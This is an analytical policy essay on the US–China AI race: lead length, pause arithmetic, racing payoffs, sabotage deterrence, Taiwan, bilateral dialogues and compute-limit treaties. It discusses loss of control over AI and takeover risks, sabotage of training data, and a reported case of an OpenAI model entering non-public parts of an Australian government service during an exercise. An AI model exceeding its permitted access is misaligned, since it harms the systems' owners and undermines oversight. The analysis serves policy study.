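A longer American lead would let American developers be more cautious with less risk of falling behind China, but it would not by itself make them more cautious. Their closest rivals are other American companies, and a longer lead over China would not change the gaps between them. The US government could use the lead to improve safety by making all of them slow down together, but it has shown little interest in doing so. A very long lead also carries a risk. If Chinese leaders thought they were about to lose for good, they would have reason to rush, sabotage American projects or even attack them.

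### The argument for a longer lead

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes a good and a bad scenario for the year 2028. In the good one, the US government has tightened export controls and stopped Chinese companies from distilling American models, and American developers are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the bad one, Chinese developers are only a few months behind.

Anthropic argues that a longer lead would ease the pressure on companies to cut testing and on governments to avoid regulation, and would give democracies "breathing room" to set rules. It also expects a longer lead to give the United States more leverage over China, including in talks about AI safety.

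Its other concern is what the Chinese Communist Party would do with the most powerful AI. Authoritarian governments have always needed many people to watch and punish everyone else. Those people can refuse, but AI could do the work without them.

The Institute for Progress makes a similar case, with more detail on how to use the lead. It wants the US government to set thresholds for the most dangerous kinds of automated AI research. If a developer crossed one, officials would encourage it to move chips and researchers to safety work, defences against misuse, or products for customers. With a longer lead, a company could do this without China overtaking it.

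Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a leader with a healthy margin can "cash in" part of it to get safety right. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes and criticises this phrase. Safety researchers learn more from advanced models than from weak ones, so on this argument a developer should build up a lead early and use it late, when the models are also most dangerous.

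Anthropic has a commercial interest here, since stricter controls would hold back its Chinese competitors. The Institute for Progress, which sells no models, reaches much the same conclusion, so the argument is still worth considering. But Anthropic recommends only tighter chip controls, action against distillation and more exports of American AI. It does not propose that American developers slow down once they are far enough ahead. In its good scenario the lead is still growing in 2028, whereas a leader that slowed down to be more careful would see its lead shrink.

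In the good scenario, China still gets models like the American ones of 2028, but not until 2029 or 2030. A police force can use a model that is two years old, so the lead would do less for people in China than for the military balance.

### A lead that bought time for repairs

Anthropic provides the best example of a developer using its lead carefully. In April 2026 it released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners. The model can find and combine software vulnerabilities on its own, and the partners could use it to repair their software first. Anthropic reports that the developers of the Firefox browser fixed almost 20 times as many security bugs that month as in an average month.

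The Institute for Progress expected Chinese organisations to have models of similar ability in wide use by the end of 2026. The American lead therefore gave defenders about eight months. If a Chinese developer had released an equally capable open model in May, defenders would have had one month.

However, Anthropic only held back a release, and it could go on training stronger models while its partners fixed their software. Pausing development would have hurt it far more, because its American rivals could have used the time to overtake it.

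### How long could the lead become?

The Institute for Progress puts the current lead at about eight months, which is within the usual range of estimates. It thinks better policy might extend the lead to more than two years, and expects the extra time to come from chips and from stopping distillation.

The United States and its allies make 50 to 100 times as much AI computing power as China does, but smuggling, rentals and licensed sales reduce the American advantage in use to about tenfold. Closing all these gaps could raise it to more than a hundredfold. That would add less time than it seems to, because methods also improve. The Institute for Progress estimates that the computing power needed for a given result may be falling at least tenfold a year. Training runs are also growing about fivefold a year, so the leader's effective computing power grows about 50-fold. If the follower has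 the same methods and its training runs are smaller in proportion to its chips, then:

lag in years = log(leader's chips ÷ follower's chips) ÷ log(yearly growth in effective computing power)

A follower with a tenth of the leader's chips is about 7 months behind, and one with a hundredth is about 14 months behind. Taking away nine-tenths of China's remaining computing power would therefore add about 7 months, which fits the Institute for Progress's estimate of "several months". If methods did not improve, the same cut would add about 17 months.

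Stopping distillation could add another seven months, according to an industry estimate that the Institute for Progress cites. American developers have an interest in a high figure, and it is hard to check. The America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that the best Chinese models have stayed a few months behind since early 2025 because their developers keep copying each new American model. But the formula also predicts a steady lag when the ratio of chips stays the same and both sides learn the same methods. Adding seven months from chips and seven from distillation to the present eight gives a lead of 22 months, so a lead of more than two years would need nearly everything to go right.

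An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, takes the opposite view, arguing that three years of chip controls failed to create a lasting gap and may have helped China catch up faster. It cites OpenRouter, a service that gives users access to many models, where Chinese open models rose from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. Those figures reflect price more than who is ahead, because many users choose a cheap model that is good enough.

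Theft could wipe out a lead of any length. A thief who copies a model's weights, the file that holds its parameters, gets the finished model without training it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, report that experts generally place AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where only level five can keep out a determined major power. A RAND estimate cited by the Institute for Progress puts the cost of a data centre built to the top levels at $277–345 million at full scale. The leading developers spend far more than that on computing power.

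Methods are harder to protect. The AI Futures Project thinks they leak so easily that all the big companies in both countries stay within about a year of each other. A government could move researchers to a guarded base and take away their phones, but many would quit.

### A twelve-month pause

If the leader stops improving its models for 12 months to work on safety, and the follower continues at the leader's old pace, the outcome depends on the size of the lead. Without diffusion, a leader that starts 6 months ahead is overtaken halfway through the pause and ends it 6 months behind, while one that starts 18 months ahead ends it 6 months ahead. The present lead is too short for a pause of this length. The 12- to 24-month lead that Anthropic hopes for would be enough, though with a 12-month lead the follower would catch up just as the pause ended.

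Diffusion makes a paused leader easier to catch, but not much easier to pass. The follower can repeat known work faster than the leader first did it. If it moved one and a half times as fast, it would close a 6-month lead in 4 months and an 18-month lead in 12. Once the two are level, copying no longer helps and the follower has to make its own discoveries. A Chinese follower would have to do so with fewer chips.

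Even the present lead is enough for short pauses like OpenAI's in 2026. But nobody knows how long the hardest safety problems would take to solve, and a longer lead would allow a longer pause if they took more than a few months.

A lead of any length gives the leader time only until the follower also reaches the dangerous stage. Suppose an American developer stops just short of AI that can speed up its own development. A Chinese developer that later reaches the same point may not stop. The American developer has until then to make the next step safe or persuade the Chinese one to wait.

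### Who would spend the lead?

Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race partly supports Anthropic's argument, because the leader takes more care when the runner-up is further behind. But the runner-up is probably American. In Anthropic's good scenario, a few companies, all American, share the frontier, so they would still be racing each other.

Anthropic's promise to delay development has the same problem, because it applies only when Anthropic thinks it is ahead. If OpenAI were a month ahead of Anthropic and both were two years ahead of China, the promise would not require Anthropic to wait.

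A rule that bound every American developer would solve this problem, and a longer lead would make such a rule easier to defend. This is the most convincing version of the argument. A single company can't safely use the national lead to slow down on its own, but a government can make all of them slow down at once. Fist, Khan and colleagues warn in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that without an international agreement, regulation could put American companies at a disadvantage to Chinese ones. That disadvantage matters less the further ahead the Americans are.

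The US government would also have to want to use the time for safety. Rendall and colleagues point out that the Trump administration seeks dominance in AI and has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people intend. The White House Accord of September 2026 is some evidence to the contrary, but it sets no limit on speed. Even Fist and colleagues are unsure whether the benefits of slowing down would outweigh the drawbacks. An administration that saw a lead as an end in itself would probably try to extend a longer lead further.

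### Would a long lead bring Beijing to terms?

The United States has had a much longer lead in a dangerous technology before. For four years after 1945 it was the only country with nuclear weapons. In 1946 it proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international agency would control atomic energy and the United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union refused, and it tested its own bomb in August 1949, when the United States had about 170.

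This is only one case, and Stalin's government had other reasons to keep inspectors out. But it shows why a large lead can make a bargain harder. A follower that expects to catch up has reason to wait for better terms, and one that doesn't may fear that a deal would make its inferiority permanent. China would be more likely to accept a limit that also held the United States back, but a leader confident of its advantage has little reason to offer one.

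### The case against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing to build AGI is against a country's own interests, even if it is likely to win. They begin by accepting what supporters of a race believe, including that AGI would bring a "decisive strategic advantage", or enough power to dominate every other country. They then argue that racing makes several disasters more likely. An AI might escape control, a small group might use an obedient one to seize power, or a rival might start a war to stop the project. Solving the technical problem of control would prevent only the first.

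Racing also makes safety research less useful. If models improve twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation. Many of them work on tests for dangerous abilities, and these tests help only if the developer can stop when a model fails one. New laws and agreements also take time, and better AI can speed them up only to a limited extent.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that the winner would gain a decisive advantage. The first country with AGI might be able to dominate one that had only today's models, but probably not one a few months behind with nearly the same technology. A decisive advantage would require a very long lead, which copying, theft and sabotage would make hard to keep.

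They set out the argument as payoffs to one of two countries, each of which can race or hold back. Katzke and Futerman (2024) do the same for a race to superintelligence in *The Manhattan Trap*, but assign different payoffs.

| View of the race | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters of racing, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe them | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
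| Adding the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Also doubting the decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Katzke and Futerman | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The top row is a prisoner's dilemma, so racing is better whatever the other country does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that this no longer holds once they doubt the decisive advantage. But with those numbers, racing is still never worse. A country earns 3 either way if its rival holds back, and if the rival races, it earns 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Their case therefore also depends on the claims that cooperation has benefits of its own and that racing makes the rival more likely to race.

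Katzke and Futerman give a much lower payoff for racing alone, because they think a lone racer would still face war, loss of control and the end of democracy at home. With their numbers, a country should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will also hold back. If the payoff for holding back together were 3 instead of 10, that chance would have to be more than one in two. Nobody can measure these payoffs, but they show that Katzke and Futerman disagree with supporters of racing about whether a country that wins alone would be safe.

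Their point about democracy applies one of Anthropic's arguments about authoritarian governments to the United States. If AI can replace the people an authoritarian government needs to enforce its orders, it can also replace the American soldiers and officials who might refuse an illegal one. A large lead over China would do nothing to prevent this and could make it easier, because the company or agency in control would have no equal abroad.

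Katzke and Futerman also concede that racing can be rational. In their example, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, but a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. Both outcomes would be equally bad for the United States, so it builds it. They propose reducing the 20% through an agreement that each country can verify.

Rendall and colleagues suggest that the leader could share its safety methods without giving up its lead, since no country gains when a rival loses control of its AI. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The United States could share AI safety methods whether it was six months or two years ahead, as long as they did not also help China build more capable models.

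### When the follower expects to lose

A long lead gives the leader time to be careful, but it can also make the follower desperate. Katzke and Futerman describe this as a dilemma about spying. If China can steal American research, it keeps up and the lead disappears. If it can't, it may conclude that only force will stop the American project. China has the least reason to attack when it thinks it might win the race, but then the race is close and the Americans have no time to spare for safety.

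War is most likely when the threatened country expects a sudden and permanent loss of power. Superintelligence might let one country find the other's missile submarines or shoot down its missiles, leaving it unable to retaliate. Even a false belief that this was about to happen could lead to an attack. James Fearon, a political scientist whom Rendall and colleagues cite, expects that countermeasures would protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence.

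Rendall and colleagues give other reasons to doubt that a preventive war is likely. Most officials still regard superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine a government attacking a nuclear power over computers that look harmless. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. They think an attack would become much more likely if the other side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

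Beijing's refusal of Nvidia's H200 chips suggests that China's leaders don't expect permanent defeat soon. A two-year U.S. lead, combined with American officials' talk of dominance, might change their minds.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. If one country tried to build superintelligence for itself, its rivals would disable the project before it succeeded. Each government would know this, so none would try. The paper calls its proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

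The attacks would start small. An agent might corrupt a model's training data, or hackers might break into a data centre. If that failed, the rival could destroy data centres or chip factories. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that something like this arrangement may arise without anyone planning it. It would be stable only if each side could see enough of what the other was doing and could stop it.

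The proposal conflicts with the plan for a long lead. Anthropic expects an overwhelming American advantage to deter aggression, whereas Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang write that superpowers "will not accept a large disadvantage". Who is right may depend on whether Beijing thinks it can still catch up. It might accept an 18-month lead if it expected to have the same models by 2030, but not if it expected the lead to keep growing indefinitely.

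Detection is the weakest part of the proposal. Under nuclear deterrence, the forbidden act is a missile launch, which satellites can see. A project to build superintelligence involves no single visible event like this, and its data centre looks like any other, so a government could attack the wrong building or wait until it was too late. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that better methods and chips will eventually let developers build superintelligence without huge data centres, so the threat of attack could delay it but not prevent it for good.

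Sabotage may also fail. Around 2010 a computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges, but Iran soon replaced them. AI companies are likely to become harder to hack as the stakes rise, partly because their own models can find and fix weaknesses. If cyberattacks stopped working, only missiles would be left, and a threat to fire missiles at a nuclear power is either not credible or extremely dangerous. Deterrence also works only if leaders on both sides understand the threat and believe it. An American president who didn't take the threat seriously might approve a project that China was prepared to attack.

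Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still do not reject sabotage, because an unrestrained race could also end in nuclear war and they can't tell which risk is greater. Sabotage makes most sense as an emergency measure against a project that is clearly close to success. If it became permanent policy, both governments would always have a reason to break into each other's data centres, and every unexplained failure could look like an attack.

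### Taiwan

A contest over AI could most easily become a war over Taiwan. TSMC's factories there make most of the world's advanced AI chips, and China claims the island as its territory. China could cut off the supply of new American chips by attacking or blockading Taiwan, without striking the United States. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

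If TSMC's factories stopped, American companies would still have the chips they already own but would lose most of the growth that keeps them ahead. SMIC, on the Chinese mainland, could go on making Huawei's chips. Export controls make this difference larger, because the less Chinese AI companies can buy from TSMC, the less they would lose without it.

That would be a small factor in Beijing's decision. Other Chinese industries depend on Taiwanese chips, and an invasion could bring war with the United States and ruin China's trade. But a government that believed it was about to lose permanently might accept risks it would otherwise refuse. Moving production out of Taiwan would make the island a less valuable target, but new chip factories take years to build.

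## What have Washington and Beijing agreed so far?

The United States and China have agreed to hold government talks on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. According to the US Treasury Secretary, their leaders also agreed that humans should take part in major military decisions. Neither government has accepted a limit on computing power or training, and the two have not published a signed agreement on AI. The steps they have agreed on could help keep an accident from becoming a crisis, but they do little to slow the race.

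| Meeting | What came out of it | How we know |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | First government talks on AI | Separate accounts, no joint statement |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Written accounts from both governments |
| Beijing, May 2026 | A promise to hold new talks on AI | Chinese announcement, American interview |
| Washington, September 2026 | An AI dialogue and an incident channel | Written statements from both governments |
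| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans should take part in major military decisions | American interview |

### Geneva and the nuclear statement

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on May 14, 2024 to discuss AI, six months after President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold the talks. Both sides called the meeting "constructive", according to Xu and Yang's *Talks open window for cooperation* (2024). But it produced no joint project or new rules, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. The two governments did not hold a second round of talks under Biden.

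In Lima that November, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States already had such a policy, so it had to change little. The statement also left both countries free to use AI elsewhere in their nuclear forces, for example to judge whether a radar signal is a missile. If a president ordered a launch because of a false alarm from such a system, that would still be consistent with the statement.

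An article from Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, argues that a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications is unrealistic. It recommends that the two governments look for narrower red lines that both could accept.

### Three summits in 2026

Trump visited Beijing from May 13 to 15, 2026. Four days later China's foreign ministry said the two leaders had agreed to hold government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the talks would develop best practices for keeping advanced models away from "nonstate actors", Semafor reported. That goal is easy to agree on in general but harder to apply to open models, which most leading Chinese developers release and anyone, including criminals, can download.

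Officials discussed AI again during trade consultations the weekend before Xi's state visit to Washington in September, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Bessent focused on the incident channel, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. After the summit, both governments announced the channel and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI.

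China's foreign ministry also said the two sides had agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The memorandum covers crises of every kind, but it could matter for AI because a misread cyberattack would do the most damage during a military crisis.

The third summit took place in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said in an interview afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". (SI, or "super intelligence", is the administration's name for AI.) In the same interview, he described the agreement as covering only "major" military operations (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

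If the agreement covers "any" decision, a drone that chooses its own targets would break it, but if it covers only "major" operations, an officer could approve an attack and then leave a thousand drones to choose targets for hours. "Involved" is also weaker than "control", the word Biden and Xi used for nuclear weapons.

Still, saying even this much would be a change for both governments. In February 2026, neither endorsed a non-binding declaration on military AI that about a third of the countries at a conference in Spain supported.

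BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a broader agreement in Shenzhen on AI safety. That report deserves little weight, because the phrase "minimum guardrails" does not appear in Xinhua's account of the meeting or in Reuters' report of Bessent's interview.

The disputes over chips continued throughout. The US Commerce Department announced its restrictions on renting computing power three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and they took effect on the day of the meeting. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting that left the disagreements over AI chips and export controls unresolved.

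### What has the dialogue done since?

The dialogue has produced no published results. In September the governments promised the "next" exchange for November, so they apparently counted the talks before the Washington summit as the first. As of November 17 they had not announced a date, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Bessent had said the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, so the leaders' conversation may have served as the November exchange. If officials also met separately, they apparently did not announce it.

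Trump and Xi are expected to meet for a fourth time at the G20 summit near Miami in mid-December. Trump told Fox News in early December that he expected Xi to come, according to Life.ru's *Трамп анонсировал встречу с Си Цзиньпином на саммите G20 в Майами* (2026). It is unclear whether they will discuss AI. Reuters expects them to address tariff cuts and the trade truce, which the Shenzhen meeting left unfinished.

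The G20 itself is unlikely to do much about AI. By July, the US government had cut back the summit's agenda and was treating the summit largely as a backdrop for the meeting with Xi (Patrick, 2026, *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'*).

### How the two governments' accounts differ

The American and Chinese statements from September are nearly identical except for the name of the technology. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said the two sides had agreed to use that term. China's State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", and Chinese officials have continued to say "AI".

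For now the two names mean the same thing, but that could change if Congress adopts a narrower definition of super intelligence. An American official might then think the channel didn't cover an accident with an ordinary chatbot, while a Chinese official expected a warning about it.

The accounts of Shenzhen differ more. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate against safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. Xinhua does not mention military decisions, but Xi's words are broad enough to include them, so the accounts don't contradict each other. Still, if a Chinese commander delegated a major attack to AI, Washington would have only Bessent's word that Xi had promised this wouldn't happen.

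In a speech on November 10, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, The Straits Times reported. China's public summary of the dialogue does not list testing. Testing would be one of the more useful topics, because better tests could make models safer without requiring either country to slow down.

The Chinese government also presents the talks as part of its wider relationship with the United States. A foreign ministry spokesman called them integral to "strategic stability" between the two countries, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). This gives the talks political support when relations are good, but also makes them easy to suspend if relations worsen. China suspended nuclear arms control talks in July 2024 because the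 United States had sold weapons to Taiwan.

### What neither side has offered

None of these statements limits the number of chips a country may own, the size of a training run or the abilities of a model. Researchers have drafted agreements that would, but neither government has publicly proposed one to the other.

Trump has rejected calls for closer cooperation with China on AI safety, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported a week after Xi left Washington. He is reluctant to add guardrails that might weaken American leadership. In September he told reporters in Ireland that "whoever wins with AI wins", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). At home he has relied on the voluntary White House Accord.

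Xi sounds more cooperative. In Washington he said that the two countries might compete on AI but could cooperate even more, and should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other", according to *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. He wants to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control, but he has not said what China would give up to achieve this. His remark about not guarding against each other is also an argument against American export controls, so it requires no concession from China.

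Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but value AI so much for global competition that "aggressive action together" is very difficult.

Some supporters of the talks don't want to expand them. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, recommend exchanging technical practices without bargaining as in arms control. They would leave out export controls, open models and Chinese access to American models. This would avoid the issues most likely to wreck the talks, but also most of what drives the race.

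Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* predicts that an intermediate arrangement will emerge over at least one or two years. Expert bodies would compare tests, diplomats and security officials would oversee them, and the governments would first adopt narrow measures on cyberattacks and biological weapons. Both countries would need institutions that can evaluate models and speak for their governments. The Treasury, which has led for the United States, can speak for the government but has no laboratory for testing models. The American testing centre, CAISI, is part of the Commerce Department, which also enforces the chip controls.

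### Would an incident channel reduce the risk?

Suppose an American model in training breaks into a Chinese bank. Chinese investigators would see an attack from American computers and could not easily tell whether it was an accident or espionage. An early warning would give them another explanation and perhaps the information they needed to stop the attack.

OpenAI's models have already come close to this. EconoTimes reported that in June 2026 one of them entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal exercise. Australia is an American ally, and a similar intrusion in China could have looked much more threatening.

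An essay published by Tsinghua CISS makes the same case from the Chinese side. It warns that governments that distrust each other could easily mistake a cyber incident involving AI for deliberate escalation.

News reports often compare the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, one of Khrushchev's messages took nearly twelve hours to reach Kennedy and be decoded. The next year the two governments set up a direct link. It used a pair of teleprinter lines rather than a telephone because written messages are harder to misunderstand.

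During the Arab–Israeli war of 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American ship by mistake. President Johnson used the link to tell Soviet leaders that the American aircraft heading for the area were only going to investigate. The Soviet navy had ships nearby and might otherwise have feared an attack.

The governments have not said who will staff the AI channel, what counts as a serious incident or how a country should respond to a warning, all of which a working hotline needs. According to EconoTimes, LaRoche argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria and an agreed response, someone could still mistake a technical accident for an attack.

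The 1963 agreement had no threshold either, only a provision that the link was for emergencies. In 1971 the Soviet Union and the United States added a duty to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might lead to a nuclear explosion. So the missing details are no reason to dismiss the channel between Washington and Beijing after three months. But the Soviet Union and the United States took eight years to add them, and AI could change a great deal in that time.

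A warning must also reach the right people. In 1995 Norway told Russia in advance that it would launch a research rocket, but the message did not reach the Russian radar crews. They reported a possible missile, and President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated. An AI warning sent to a finance ministry on a Sunday could also fail to reach the people who need it.

Private companies make this harder. Kennedy's government controlled American missiles, but an AI accident would probably start at a company, which would have to notice it, understand it and tell officials before they could warn Beijing. California gives developers up to 15 days to report most critical safety incidents to the state, but a rule for the channel would have to set a deadline closer to hours.

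Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* points out that arms control dealt mainly with states threatening other states, while AI also brings threats from other groups and from models that don't do what their developers intended. This could make warnings easier to send, because a government loses less face by reporting a company's mistake than its own. It also makes them easier to abuse, because a government could report a cyberattack it had ordered as an accident, and proving otherwise might mean revealing what its models can do.

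The most serious doubt about a crisis line is whether anyone would answer it. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, although the two militaries had had a direct line for years. Chinese officials have often refused to talk when they are angry, which is when a crisis line is needed.

Even so, the channel is probably worth having. It takes little effort and can work without either side trusting the other's intentions, as long as both want to avoid an accidental war. Semafor reported that some critics think official talks with China could backfire. That risk is greater when the two sides discuss how models work than when one warns the other that a model has escaped.

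The channel should have little effect on how carefully developers work, because a company with a one-month lead has the same reason to shorten its tests whether or not Washington can call Beijing. If officials came to believe that a phone call could contain any accident, they might even worry less about preventing one.

### Wider forums and unofficial talks

China prefers the United Nations as the main channel for negotiating rules on AI. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess AI and an annual dialogue in which all member states can discuss its governance. A month later, an American official told the Security Council that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to assert central control over AI. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the council on the technology's risks in September 2026, the day before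 Xi's talks at the White House.

At a conference in July 2025, Chinese Premier Li Qiang also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably to be based in Shanghai. At the same conference a year later, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the global South, Asia Times (2026) reported. These partnerships may help China spread its models and standards, but they can do little about the most powerful models as long as the United States, which has most of the world's AI chips, stays out.

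Unofficial meetings have gone further than official ones, as they usually can, because the participants cannot commit their governments. *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (Ruwitch, 2026) describes a network of such talks at think tanks and universities. One of them, in October 2025, ended with a joint text recognising that AI poses systemic risks that no country can handle alone (National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, 2026).

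Some participants also have influence at home. The newsletter AI Safety in China reports that Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, called for cooperation on catastrophic AI risks in February 2026, three months before the Beijing summit. Many others had called for the same thing, so it is hard to know how much such appeals contributed to the new dialogue.

The most specific proposals have come from scientists. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, a group that included Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Andrew Yao of China proposed several red lines for AI, including that no system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Neither government has adopted that rule, although both say that AI must stay under human control.

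## What could a limit on computing power cover, and how could it be checked?

An agreement could limit the number of AI chips in each country, the size of a computing cluster, the number of operations in a single training run, or how fast any of these grows. With enough access, inspectors could probably check a limit on very large clusters today. Nobody can yet reliably verify what a rival's cluster is computing without seeing the rival's secrets, though a few years of work might change that. The limits that are easiest to check would still allow models as large as today's best. Limits low enough to rule those models out are much harder to check, because a country could break some of them with a thousand hidden chips.

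### Why computing power is the usual target

Most proposals start with chips because governments can count them and few companies make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. With so few producers, a handful of inspection teams could watch most of the world's production.

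Counting chips is not enough to check a limit, because the same AI chip can train a dangerous model, translate documents or recommend films. Enriched uranium has few uses, and *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives this difference as a reason why AI agreements are harder to verify than nuclear ones.

### What an agreement could limit

Each kind of limit has a different weakness:

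- A cap on chip stocks is simple, but it restricts harmless uses as much as dangerous ones. Freezing stocks where they are would also preserve an American advantage of about seven to one.
- A cap on cluster size restricts how many chips can work together. Inspectors can check it partly from outside, but a small cluster can still train a large model if its owner is patient.
- A cap on operations per training run applies to the models themselves and treats both countries alike. To check it, inspectors have to know what the chips are doing.
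- A cap on growth, for example on yearly chip production, leaves existing services alone. It also leaves existing chips free to train new models.

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, four of which set numerical limits. One is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that thinks superintelligence built with current methods would probably cause human extinction. The other three are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*.

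| Proposal | Training runs banned above | Approval, licence or monitoring above | Limits on computing speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | 10^24 operations | 10^22 operations | Monitoring above 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | None given | None given |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 | 10^25 | Licence above about 100 H100s, ban above about 10,000 |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 | 10^25 | Licence above about 1,000 H100s, ban above about 100,000 |

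The two highest limits would allow a training run twice as large as Grok 4's, the largest on public record. In 2024, MIRI's limit would have ruled out DeepSeek's V3, which took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations to train.

### MIRI's draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out MIRI's draft as a full legal text. The treaty would let people keep using existing models but stop developers from making much better ones. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval and could use only methods on an approved list. Developers could keep training a model that existed before the treaty, but with no more than 10^23 operations.

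Anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. At 40% of peak speed, 16 H100s would need five years to perform 10^24 operations, so the owner of a small unmonitored cluster could not practically break the ban.

The United States and China would run the treaty through an Executive Council that could act only when both agreed. A technical body would do the daily work, and either country could veto its decisions. In an emergency, the body's director could change a limit at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both countries approved it. Members would deny AI chips to countries that did not join. They could also impose sanctions on anyone building superintelligence and, if sanctions failed, disrupt the project by other means.

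The most contentious part of the treaty is a ban on research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the treaty harder to verify, though specialised work such as self-driving cars would be exempt. The treaty could last for decades, until researchers had a record of solving the safety problems. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up its lead, that governments could misuse the monitoring of chips and researchers, and that the political will for the treaty does not exist. They suggest starting with confidence-building measures and adding the limits in stages.

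### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes a different agreement, called Plan A, through a story about the next 14 years. The story is a recommendation, not a forecast. In the timetable summarised by Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, pause development in 2035, when AI matches top human experts, and restart in 2040.

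*Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the project, describes a plan in which the US and Chinese governments first take joint control of the supply of new chips and establish where the existing ones are. They then move nearly all chips into data centres that each side's auditors can inspect. Training stops at first and resumes after negotiations, under a capability ceiling that both countries raise at the same rate. Each country regulates its own companies and checks on the other, without a world regulator.

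MIRI's draft would ban dangerous research, while Plan A would make it transparent. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, leading companies would have to publish their algorithms and give others access to their models, but not to the weights. If one country disliked what it saw, the two countries could negotiate a ban.

Plan A also lets the number of chips grow while holding back new algorithms. *Additional research for Plan A* argues that a secret project can pick up algorithms from others, but not chips. Tom Davidson criticizes this choice because companies could use the extra chips to race as soon as the agreement collapsed.

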